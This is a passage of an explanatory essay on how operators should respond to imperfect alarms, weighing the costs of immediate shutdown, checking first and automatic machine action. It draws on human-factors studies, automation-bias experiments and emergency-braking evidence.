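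Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms in 1988. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while monitoring a numerical display. The graded alarms could help them divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load, but the experiment had only four participants.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product, 30% of which were faulty. A plain alarm sounded for 68 of every 100 containers and was right 43% of the time. The graded system also gave 68 alerts, but split them into 16 alarms that were right 88% of the time and 52 warnings that were right 29% of the time.

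When participants couldn't check the containers themselves, they acted on about 70% of the plain alarms. With the graded system, they acted on 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions overall. When they could check, they made equally few wrong decisions with either system, but got more of their other work done with the graded one.

Graded alarms can reduce wrong decisions without reducing missed hazards. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk repeated the comparison without the option to check and found that the graded systems reduced unnecessary repairs but not missed faults. About half of the faults that the system detected produced only a warning, and participants ignored most warnings. They had little reason to act on them, because they lost the same two points for an unnecessary repair as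 for a missed fault. At a plant where a failure costs as much as 50 shutdowns, ignoring a warning that is right 29% of the time would be a serious mistake.

A graded alarm could do more for the plant in the running example. If it used both the original threshold and the higher one, it would give 172 alarms, of which 73 were true, and 413 warnings, of which 17 were true. Even a warning would mean a 4% chance of a hazard, enough to justify a shutdown. If the operator acted on 99% of alarms but only 31% of warnings, as Wiczorek and Manzey's participants did, the total cost would still be about 1,421, compared with about 2,260 for an operator who acted on 70% of plain alarms. The cost would be lower because most real hazards would trigger an alarm rather than a warning. Both costs may be underestimates, though, because every signal at the plant is less likely to be true than its counterpart in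 the experiment, so operators may act on fewer of them.

Other tests have been less favourable. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to do a steering task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. A three-level alert was no better overall than a two-level one, and it slowed the pilots' responses when the steering was difficult. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether the three-level alert was a true likelihood alarm, because its levels depended on how close the aircraft would come. The experiments also provide evidence against raising the threshold. When the alert gave four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied with it less than when the two errors were equally common, but they detected conflicts more accurately and steered better. However, they could also see the traffic themselves, so they didn't have to rely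 on the alert alone.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared two-level and four-level advice from an automated aid in a simulated baggage check. When the aid was right 90% of the time, people given four-level advice were worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than both people given two-level advice and the aid on its own. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion. At 70% and 80% reliability, the difference between the two kinds of advice was not significant. The study had only six participants at each level of reliability, so none of these results is firm.

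People may also treat a graded alarm as a simpler one. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, participants with a four-level system acted on all 16 red alarms and 12 of 18 amber warnings, but on only one of 34 yellow warnings. They treated yellow much like green, as if the designer had raised the threshold. The same laboratory later tested a plain alarm set at that middle threshold, between yellow and amber. Participants almost always followed it and missed fewer faults than people using any of the other systems, even though the alarm itself missed more.

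That is good evidence for a higher threshold where hazards are common. In that test, 69% of alarms were correct, which was achievable because 30% of the containers were faulty. At the plant, where a hazard develops in only 1% of shifts, making alarms that reliable would mean missing about 45% of hazards, assuming the scores follow the bell curves usual in signal detection theory. Even if the operator obeyed every alarm, the total cost would be about 2,330, slightly more than with the original alarm and an operator who ignores three alarms in ten.

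## The case for checking before acting

Operators who obey every alarm will shut the plant down needlessly 495 times, but raising the alarm threshold would make them miss more hazards. People who favour checking treat an alarm as evidence of a hazard rather than an order to shut down. If operators can look at other instruments, they should do so before paying for a shutdown.

Suppose a check costs a tenth of a shutdown and always reveals whether the hazard is real. The operator checks all 585 alarms, shuts down for the 90 true ones and still suffers the 10 failures that the alarm missed:

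585 × 0.1 + 90 × 1 + 10 × 50 = 648.5

Obeying every alarm costs 1,085, so checking cuts the total by 40% without causing extra failures. This assumes the check finishes within the time available.

### When a check is worth its cost

Doctors who suspect a disease face the same choice and can treat it at once, test for it first or do neither. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) defined two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the "testing threshold", the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment threshold", it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

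Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation, presents a similar rule for alarms and credits it to Jessie Yang, who supervised the work. If a check costs k and always reveals the truth, the plant's operator should check when the probability of a hazard, p, lies in this range:

k/(L − C) < p < 1 − k/C

C is again the cost of a shutdown and L the cost of a failure. At the lower limit, the cost of the check equals the expected saving from catching a hazard, p(L − C). At the upper limit, it equals the expected saving from avoiding a needless shutdown, (1 − p)C.

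If a check costs 0.1, checking is worthwhile when the probability of a hazard is between 0.2% and 90%. The alarm's predictive value of 15.4% is well inside this range, so the operator should check when it sounds. When the alarm is silent, the probability of a hazard is only 0.1%, so checking isn't worthwhile. A higher checking cost narrows the range from both ends until, at a cost of 0.98, the limits meet at the cost–loss ratio of 2% and no alarm is worth checking.

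The range also narrows if the check can be wrong. This table assumes that a check costs 0.1 and never confirms a false alarm, but sometimes overlooks a real hazard:

| Real hazards the check overlooks | Cost of a failure | Check when the probability is between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.2% and 90% |
| 5% | 50 | 0.2% and 26% |
| 10% | 50 | 0.2% and 15.3% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.02% and 3.5% |

If the check overlooks 10% of real hazards, the upper limit falls just below the alarm's predictive value, and the operator should shut down without checking. The loss from wrongly dismissing nine of the 90 true alarms outweighs what the plant saves by checking the other alarms.

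This problem gets worse as failures become more costly. If a failure costs 500, even a check that misses only 5% of real hazards is too unreliable to justify delaying a shutdown, which supports acting at once when a failure would be catastrophic. Checking would still be useful at such a plant on shifts when no alarm sounds, because at that cost a 0.1% chance of a hazard would be high enough to justify it.

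### What people do when they can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 participants in total, on how people use checks. As in the tests of graded alarms, participants ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system inspected containers. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and sounded for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, so that the alarms had predictive values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in five groups. Participants earned two points for a right decision and lost two for either kind of error.

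In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. They obeyed nearly all alarms with predictive values of 70% or 90%. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. Another 16 obeyed some alarms and ignored others, even though they could not tell which were true, and three obeyed almost all of them.

The second experiment let 80 people check a container by opening an image of its temperature. The image was always accurate, but checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. Checking was the most common response when 70% or fewer of the alarms were true. Of the 32 people with the two least reliable alarms, only two ignored more than half of their alarms by the end. Even when 90% of alarms were true, only five of 16 people obeyed nearly all of them without checking.

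People with less reliable alarms made better decisions. Participants responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, because they checked almost every one. When 70% were true, they responded correctly to only 82%, because they more often acted without checking.

Manzey and colleagues call constantly checking unreliable alarms "over-checking" because it takes time from other work. Participants whose alarms were right half the time or less placed about 61 orders in each block of 100 containers, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The difference of 14 orders was worth 21 points. When only 10% of alarms were right, checking every alarm in a block would catch only about four faulty containers, worth 16 points. By this rough calculation, these participants would have scored slightly higher by ignoring the alarms. At a plant where a failure costs as much as 50 shutdowns, the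 same checking would be well worth the effort.

When the check was lengthened to about 14 seconds in the third experiment, people checked only slightly less often, and just three of 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth, the check took eight seconds again, but participants had an extra task, exchanging coolant between tanks. They now ignored most alarms with a predictive value of 10% and obeyed most with a predictive value of 70%. Checking remained the most common response only at 30% and 50%.

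The extra work also made people less likely to check when the alarm was silent. When 93% of silences were correct, participants in the second experiment checked about 40% of them, but those with the extra task checked only about 9%. If a plant relies on these checks, its operators therefore need time to make them, especially in an emergency, when they may have several problems at once.

Wiczorek and Manzey point out that ignoring alarms harms safety, while checking all of them reduces productivity. Graded alarms could help by showing operators which signals to check. At the plant, a full alarm would mean a 42% chance of a hazard and a warning a 4% chance. If a check misses 5% of real hazards, the operator should check only when the chance of a hazard is below 26%, so the best policy is to shut down at once for an alarm and check each warning. This would cost about 772 over 10,000 shifts,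 compared with 869 for checking every signal and 1,085 for shutting down at every signal.

### How checking changes with experience

People may check less as they get used to an alarm. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while an automated aid warned of threats in a drone's pictures. Participants could look at the pictures themselves, but this interrupted the joystick task. The aid's alarms were right 70% of the time. Over 100 trials, the share of alarms that participants obeyed without looking rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last. Their scores for detecting threats barely changed, while their joystick scores rose by almost 30%, so skipping the check usually benefited them.

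By the end, 16 people obeyed more than 90% of alarms without checking, and 15 did so for fewer than 10%. The group average was 54%, but few people were close to it, so an employer who knew only the average would have a poor idea of how any one operator would respond.

Schuler repeated the experiment with 125 students and five alarms, whose predictive values ranged from 18% to 67%. Participants earned up to 5 points for a correct decision about a threat, but when they checked, they scored an average of 3.97 fewer points on the joystick task. By the rule above, checking would have raised their total score only if the predictive value was both above 79% and below 21%, which is impossible. Participants would have scored highest by always obeying alarms with predictive values above 50% and always ignoring those with values below 50%.

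They moved towards this strategy slowly. In the first quarter, the five groups checked between 63% and 85% of alarms, and in the last quarter they still checked between 40% and 65%. Nobody had told them how accurate the aid was, so they had to learn this as they went. The estimate of how much each check hurt their performance on the joystick task is also uncertain, because people who checked often may have been worse at that task anyway. Still, the results suggest that many people keep checking even when it does them more harm than good.

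Schuler also combined data from 22 earlier studies and estimated that people switch from mostly checking alarms to mostly obeying them at a predictive value of about 70%. This figure is rough because only three of the studies measured how often people checked alarms. The plant's alarm has a predictive value of 15.4%, so far below 70% that an operator who could check it quickly probably would.

### When the AI influences the check

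In these experiments, the check revealed the truth, but a real operator often has to interpret an unclear gauge or picture, and the AI's advice may influence that interpretation. The main objection to checking is that it helps only if the operator's judgement is independent of the AI.

Suppose a high temperature reading is nine times as likely in a dangerous shift as in a safe one. After the plant's alarm, the odds of a hazard are 18 to 99, and a high reading raises them to 162 to 99, a probability of 62%. This calculation assumes the reading is evidence independent of the alarm. The reading adds nothing if the alarm and the gauge use the same faulty sensor, or if the operator sees an ambiguous reading as high only because the alarm has sounded.

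Even an independent judgement may be too weak to change the decision. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes an operator who must clean a container once it is empty. Given the costs and error rates in the example, the operator should start cleaning whenever the sensor indicates that the container is empty, even if the operator suspects that the sensor is wrong. An operator who follows this policy adds nothing to the decision.

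An experiment shows how strongly an AI can influence the person who is supposed to check it. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability of an emergency, its notes pointing out relevant data, both or neither.

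In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants performed 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants could tell emergencies from other cases without AI, so a fall of 100% means they had lost this ability completely.

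The AI did poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own. Participants could in theory have corrected its mistakes, but its misleading predictions led them to misjudge these cases too. Further analysis suggested that they couldn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong.

The harm on an ordinary ward could be much smaller, because the largest drops in performance come from the cases in which the AI was most misleading. Most participants were also undergraduates, who rated cases on a screen and couldn't examine the patient. But the experiment shows that a human check can fail when the AI is wrong, even though it is meant to catch those errors.

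### Showing the data first

Defenders of checking reply that operators should see the underlying data beside the AI's advice or, better, before it. Placing the data beside the advice did not protect the nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants saw every patient's vital signs and laboratory results, whether or not they had help from the AI. The AI's prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect of the notes.

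Showing the data first might work better, since operators could form a view before learning the AI's conclusion. The nurse experiment didn't test this. It is also hard with an alarm, because the sound that prompts an operator to check the gauges also reveals the AI's conclusion. A designer could at least withhold the AI's score and reasons until the operator had looked at the readings and recorded a judgement, but this would use up some of the time available.

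A separate instrument that gives a clear answer is safer than a second opinion on the same data. The temperature image in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, for example, needed no interpretation.

Designers can also have the AI withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making diagnoses. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians were right 63% of the time on their own, 53% with its predictions and 62% when it withheld the doubtful ones. But withholding predictions also increased false negatives, the most harmful kind of error for the plant.

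The cost of this influence to the plant depends on whether it leads the operator to act or to hold back. In the same cases, clinicians wrongly diagnosed a disease in 28% of healthy patients on their own and in 44% with the AI's predictions. If the plant's operator wrongly confirmed 44% of false alarms but never dismissed a true one, the total cost would be about 866, still well below the 1,085 for obeying every alarm. An AI that wrongly signals that all is well can do more damage. Suppose an operator on routine rounds would have caught five of the ten hazards that the alarm misses, but stops looking closely because the alarm is silent. The plant then has five more failures, at a net cost of 245.

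## The case for letting the machine act on its own

Checking a warning is useful only if the operator can finish while there is still time to act. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, points out that a collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact. A distracted driver has to look up, understand the warning and press the brake, which can take most of that time. On this view, a system that detects a hazard too late for a person to respond should act on it itself.

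Even people who respond at once can fail. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, heard the ground-proximity alarm and immediately applied full thrust to climb. They had earlier extended the speed brakes, wing panels that slow the aircraft, and forgot to retract them. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that a mechanism that retracted the speed brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since a pilot would rarely want speed brakes and full thrust together.

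### Comparing the operator with the machine

In 2000, Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people work with automation, proposed choosing between a human and an automatic response by comparing their expected values. Their method multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. With the plant's costs, the machine is the better choice when:

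p × (operator's miss rate − machine's miss rate) × (L − C) > (1 − p) × (machine's false-alarm rate − operator's false-alarm rate) × C

Here p is the base rate, and C and L are the costs of a shutdown and a failure, as before. The operator's miss rate includes hazards for which the alarm sounded but the operator did nothing. The left side is what the plant saves if the machine responds to more hazards than the operator would, and the right side is what the plant loses if the machine also shuts it down more often without cause.

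An operator who acts on a random 60% of alarms fails to act on 46% of hazards and shuts down in 3% of safe shifts, compared with 10% and 5% for a machine that acts on every alarm. The machine reduces expected losses from hazards by 0.01 × 0.36 × 49, or 0.176 per shift, and increases the expected cost of needless shutdowns by 0.99 × 0.02 × 1, or 0.020. Over 10,000 shifts, automation saves the plant a net 1,566.

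An operator who can check every alarm quickly and accurately does better than the machine, with a total cost of 648.5 instead of 1,085. But this comparison includes only the accuracy of each response, not its speed. If the checks took too long for just nine of the 90 true alarms, the extra failures would give the machine the lower total cost again.

### Who should abort a take-off

Inagaki included time in a similar analysis of what should happen when an engine alarm sounds during an airliner's take-off run. Every take-off has a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should abort. At or above V1, the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what is happening, decide and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and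 a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

Inagaki calculated the expected loss once the alert has sounded and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide at speeds far below V1, but the computer should decide when the speed is very close to V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

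Whether a pilot should abort a takeoff can change within seconds. Suppose V1, the last speed at which the pilot can safely start to abort, is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second. If the alert sounds at 100 knots, the pilot has ten seconds before V1 and can look at the engine instruments. If it sounds at 136 knots, only one second is left. A pilot who then takes three seconds to decide to abort will start braking at 148 knots, when aborting is no longer the right decision, and may run off the end of the runway. A computer can decide in a fraction of a second, although a faulty sensor can still cause it to decide wrongly.

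Inagaki also considered leaving the decision with the pilot at every speed. This would require the display to show "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", because an engine failure means "abort" below V1 and "go" above it. In experiments, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that people made less accurate decisions with a better display alone than when authority could pass between them and the computer.

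### What a false alarm costs when the machine acts

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared warning a driver with braking automatically. In their model, the vehicle ahead slows sharply, and a computer responds if it detects the danger and finds that the driver isn't braking. The probability of preventing a crash is:

with a warning: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer sees that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

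with automatic braking: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer sees that the driver isn't braking)

If these probabilities are 90%, 99% and 70%, a warning prevents 62% of crashes and automatic braking prevents 89%. Automatic braking can't do worse on this measure, because it doesn't depend on the driver's response.

A false alarm is equally likely in a warning system and an automatic braking system, but it does more harm when the machine acts. A driver can ignore a false warning, whereas needless braking may cause the car behind to crash into theirs. Designers can reduce false alarms by letting the computer collect evidence for longer. Inagaki and Sheridan note that in a warning system this leaves the driver less time to react. An automatic brake can wait longer because it doesn't have to allow time for a person to respond.

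An automatic shutdown may also cost the plant more if it is more abrupt than one an operator would carry out. With 585 alarms and ten failures, the machine's total cost is 585 times the cost of an automatic shutdown, plus 500. The machine is cheaper than the operator who acts on 60% of alarms as long as an automatic shutdown costs less than about 3.7 times as much as an ordinary one.

In some systems, a false alarm can cause the machine to create a hazard. An artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes has a glucose sensor, a controller that calculates doses and a pump that delivers insulin. Too little insulin makes blood glucose dangerously high and too much makes it dangerously low, so stopping the pump whenever something seems wrong is not a safe default.

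*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) describes software that corrects the controller's doses before the pump delivers them. It predicts whether and when the patient's glucose will rise above 180 or fall below 70 milligrams per decilitre. If it predicts a hazard, it plans a series of doses to bring glucose back to the target range. In simulations of faults and cyberattacks, the software prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for a method that used only fixed rules and 52.7% for one that used only data.

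KnowSafe created no new hazards in these simulations. But its design assumes that the glucose readings are trustworthy or that another system has already caught any false ones. If a false reading got through, the software could change a safe dose into a harmful one.

### Automatic emergency braking

The best field evidence for automatic action comes from cars that brake when a collision is imminent. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared police-reported crash rates. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often. The difference fits Inagaki and Sheridan's model, in which a warning fails whenever the driver doesn't respond.

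Cars with both warnings and automatic braking were also hit from behind 20% more often, which is the kind of harm Inagaki and Sheridan feared. The crash rates don't show how much of the increase came from false alarms, since necessary braking can also surprise the driver behind. Every two-car rear-end crash involves one car in front and one behind, so an average car is about as likely to hit the car ahead as to be hit from behind. The overall effect was therefore still strongly positive, because halving the first risk outweighs a 20% rise in the second.

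False activations are harder to count. In 2022, American regulators opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of sudden braking with nothing in the way, and in 2024 they widened it to nearly 3 million. Complaints can reveal a problem but not how often it occurs, because many drivers never report a false activation, especially if it causes no damage.

The United States plans to make the technology compulsory. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the road safety regulator NHTSA, requires all new light vehicles to have forward collision warnings and automatic braking, including braking for pedestrians. It also includes tests for false activations, such as driving a car over a steel plate in the road.

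Ford Authority's *Trump Admin Delays Biden Era Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025) reports a forecast that the rule will save at least 360 lives a year. A carmakers' lobby group sued after the regulator refused to reconsider the rule, and the Trump administration then postponed its effective date to March 20, 2025. As of March 2026, the lawsuit was on hold while the government reviewed the rule, and carmakers still had until September 2029 to comply, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

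### Who is responsible

If a machine acts wrongly before anyone can intervene, it may be unclear who is to blame. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list the AI's owner, operator, manufacturer and designer among the candidates. They discuss the example of a security robot that injures a child in a shopping mall. The legal scholar Lior favours holding liable whoever created an excessive risk compared with the risk the victim created. A court that followed this approach could hold a company responsible even if no employee had made the final decision.

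Requiring a person to approve the action may not make anyone more accountable in practice. Inagaki and Sheridan question whether it is fair to blame people for failing to prevent an accident when they had almost no time to respond. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett complains that designers let automation act freely but still hold a person responsible for the outcome, even though people are poor at watching for rare problems.

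Measuring how much a person contributes to a decision is one way to test whether they really have a role in it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* assigns a zero share of responsibility to the container-cleaning operator, who should follow the sensor every time. Automating the cleaning would remove the operator's formal approval without losing any useful judgement.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a limit on how much a person can add. It uses sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone or something can tell dangerous cases from safe ones. The combined sensitivity of a person and a machine is at most:

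√(person's sensitivity² + machine's sensitivity²)

The plant's alarm has a sensitivity of about 2.9. An operator with a sensitivity of 1 could raise their combined sensitivity to only 3.1, enough to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 3.5% without missing more hazards. If the operator were as good as the alarm and judged independently, the combined sensitivity would be 4.1 and the false-alarm rate could fall to about 0.2%. The case for keeping a person in charge is therefore much stronger when that person has good evidence of their own and enough time to use it.

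### Loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating an industrial process can make problems with its human operators worse. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever the machine can't. Operators then get less practice but face unusually difficult situations.

Automation can also hide a problem until it is severe. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a 1994 flight near Chicago on which ice built up on the wings of an ATR-72. The crew could see the ice but didn't know that the autopilot was countering the aircraft's growing tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it switched itself off, as designed. The aircraft rolled sharply to the right and crashed before the surprised crew could regain control.

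This is a serious objection to automation that works continuously and then hands a crisis to a person. It has less force against emergency braking, because drivers still brake for themselves every day and stay in practice at ordinary driving, though they may pay less attention if they expect the car to save them. Designers of continuous automation can have the system show how hard it is working, warn people before it reaches its limit, and return control to the operator from time to time, although Inagaki cites evidence that switching back and forth too often makes people perform worse.

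A person and a machine can also work against each other. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot then pushed the nose down to descend without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot pushed it up harder, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. A machine that can act on its own therefore needs a clear rule for when the person can overrule it, and the person has to know how to overrule it.

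### Automatic actions that buy time

A designer can let the machine act while leaving the person in charge for as long as possible. When one system for combat aircraft predicts a collision with the ground, it first tells the pilot to pull up. If the pilot makes a strong enough manoeuvre, the system does nothing more. If the pilot doesn't respond, perhaps because they have lost consciousness, the system flies the aircraft away from the ground.

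Another option is to give the operator a limited time to veto the machine's action. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. They compared a computer that waited for approval, one that acted unless vetoed in time, and one that acted first and then informed the operator. The veto system finished fastest on average, and the system that acted first placed the least mental load on the operator.

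The machine can also resist a dangerous action without preventing it. Inagaki and Sheridan describe two ways a car could respond when its driver is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. "Soft protection" stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can overcome the resistance. "Hard protection" temporarily ignores the driver's steering. If the computer is wrong about the other car, a driver under soft protection can still change lanes, for example to avoid something in the road.

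At the plant, the machine could automatically lower the pressure when the alarm sounded, giving the operator time to check before deciding on a shutdown. If this cost 0.1 each time and a perfect check cost another 0.1, the total over 10,000 shifts would be:

585 × 0.1 + 585 × 0.1 + 90 × 1 + 10 × 50 = 707

That is much less than the 1,085 for an automatic shutdown at every alarm. It is 58.5 more than for checking without lowering the pressure, but lowering it would be worthwhile if this prevented a failure during the operator's check in even two of the 90 true alarms. Software that holds back an AI agent's action until a person has reviewed it applies the same idea.

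Letting the machine take a temporary action on its own works only if that action is safe and easy to undo. Lowering a vessel's pressure for 20 minutes may meet both conditions, but pausing an insulin pump for too long can harm the patient. Braking gently at first might give a driver time to take over, but a car one second from a collision must brake hard.

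## How the time before failure decides between stopping and checking

Checking a warning first can avoid a needless shutdown, but a real hazard keeps developing during the check. The choice between checking and stopping therefore depends on how many real hazards would become failures before the check is finished.

Let π be the alarm's predictive value, C the cost of a shutdown, L the cost of a failure and k the cost of a check. The letter q now stands for the chance that a real hazard matures before the check ends, meaning that it is then too late to prevent the failure. The average cost per alarm is:

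stopping at once: C

ignoring the alarm: πL

checking first: k + π[C + (L − C)q]

An operator who checks pays k whether the alarm is true or false. A false alarm costs nothing more. A true alarm also costs C if the operator shuts down in time, or L if the hazard matures first. The formula assumes that the check always reveals whether the alarm is true and that a shutdown works immediately.

Checking costs less than stopping when:

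q < [C(1 − π) − k] / [π(L − C)]

The numerator is the loss a check avoids by preventing needless shutdowns, minus the cost of the check. The denominator is the extra loss if every real hazard led to failure during the check. Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for doctors compare the same three choices, but this condition also accounts for the danger of delay.

At the plant, π is 15.4%, a shutdown costs 1, a failure costs 50 and a check costs 0.1. The limit on q is therefore 0.746/7.54, or 9.9%. Checking costs less than stopping only if fewer than about nine of the 90 true alarms would become failures during the check. Ignoring the alarm costs 7.7 on average, compared with 1 for stopping.

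### How much time a check needs

Suppose a hazard is equally likely to mature in any minute, however long it has already lasted. The time to failure then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that a hazard matures during a check of t minutes is:

q = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the mean time to failure. For a ten-minute check, q stays below 9.9% only if m is more than about 96 minutes.

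The mean time before failure has to be nearly ten times as long as the check because some hazards mature much sooner than average. The sticking valve described earlier always left 25 minutes to act, so a ten-minute check was safe. If the time available were exponentially distributed with a mean of 25 minutes, a third of real hazards would mature during the same check. An operator needs to know how soon the fastest failures come, which the average may not show.

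A quicker check lowers the required mean time to failure in proportion. If the operator could find out the truth in one minute, a mean time to failure of just under ten minutes would be enough. A higher failure cost raises the required time. With a failure cost of 500, the limit on q falls to about 1%, and a ten-minute check is worthwhile only if the mean time to failure is more than about 17 hours.

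### Why a better alarm leaves less reason to check

Suppose an engineer cuts the false-alarm rate of the plant's alarm from 5% to 0.5% without changing its miss rate. Over 10,000 shifts, it now gives about 50 false alarms instead of 495, and still gives 90 true ones.

| | False-alarm rate of 5% | False-alarm rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | 15.4% | 64.5% |
| Average saving from a check, if no hazard matures during it | 0.746 | 0.255 |
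| Average extra loss if every real hazard matures during the check | 7.54 | 31.6 |
| Limit on q | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Mean time to failure needed for a ten-minute check | 96 minutes | 21 hours |

Checking before stopping the plant can save money only if the alarm is false, but could lead to the loss of the plant if the alarm is true. With a better alarm, a smaller share of alarms are false, so the expected saving from checking falls and the expected loss rises.

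The improvement is still worth having. Stopping at every alarm from the better system leads to a total loss of 639.5 over 10,000 shifts, slightly less than the 648.5 from checking every alarm from the old one with no time limit. But the plant gets this benefit only if it changes its procedures along with the alarm. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, most people still checked at least some alarms when 90% of them were true, which could be harmful where hazards develop quickly.

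### Checking when the alarm is silent

The alarm stays silent in 9,415 of the plant's 10,000 shifts, and a hazard is developing in ten of those silent shifts. A routine check in a silent shift therefore gains an average of (10/9,415) × 49, or 0.052, which is only about half the loss from making the check.

If the alarm missed 30% of hazards instead of 10%, there would be 30 hazards among 9,435 silent shifts. The average gain would be 0.156, so routine checks would be worthwhile. The break-even miss rate is about 19%. A manager who doesn't know the plant's miss rate can't tell whether it is above or below this level, and missed hazards are harder to count than false alarms.

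These gains require the operator to find every missed hazard in time. With a 30% miss rate, routine checks are still worthwhile if they catch about 64% of missed hazards before it is too late. Even that may be difficult because the operator has no signal for when to look, and checking the gauges at the start of a shift can't reveal a valve that sticks an hour later.

*Machine Monitoring Using Probability Thresholds and System Operating Characteristics* (Pollock and Alden, 1995) studies how to time such checks on a factory machine that may start producing scrap without any obvious sign. After each sensor reading, the method updates the probability that the machine has failed, and calls for a check once that probability reaches a threshold. If the readings carry no information, the probability is the chance that the machine has failed since the last check. A machine with a constant failure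 rate then needs checks at regular intervals, while one that wears out needs them increasingly often.

A long silence is also less reassuring if the alarm keeps missing the same type of hazard. Suppose hazards at the plant could lie dormant for days. If the alarm had a fresh 90% chance of catching each one on every shift, the probability of a hidden hazard would stay near 0.1% however long the silence lasted. If a broken sensor made the alarm miss every hazard of one type, the probability would grow by about 0.1 percentage points a shift and reach 0.2%, the level that justifies a check, after about two shifts.

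### Time to check, time only to stop, and no time for a person

When time is shorter still, even an operator who stops the plant without checking may be too slow. Suppose the operator needs one minute to react to an alarm, while a machine reacts instantly. The automatic shutdown costs 1.5 instead of 1 because it is more abrupt. The machine is then the cheaper choice if more than about 6.6% of real hazards would mature within that minute, which happens when the mean time to failure is less than about 15 minutes. The plant therefore has three regimes:

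| Regime | Mean time to failure | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | More than about 96 minutes | Check, and shut down if the hazard is real |
| Time only to stop | About 15 to 96 minutes | The operator shuts down at once |
| No time for a person | Less than about 15 minutes | The machine shuts down the plant |

A TCAS instruction leaves a pilot time only to obey, and an engine alarm just before V1 leaves no time for a person.

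An unreliable check raises the first boundary, because wrongly dismissing a true alarm does as much harm as finding out too late. If the check overlooks 5% of real hazards, only about another 5% can mature before it ends, so the mean time to failure has to be more than about 189 minutes instead of 96. If it overlooks 10%, no mean time to failure is long enough.

A slower shutdown leaves less time for checking. If shutting down took 25 minutes in the valve example instead of five, only five minutes would be left for checking, and an operator who spent ten would lose the vessel whenever the alarm was real. If the shutdown took 35 minutes, neither a person nor a machine could save the vessel after the alarm sounded. The plant would need an earlier alarm or a faster way to relieve the pressure.

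### Why the evidence required falls near a deadline

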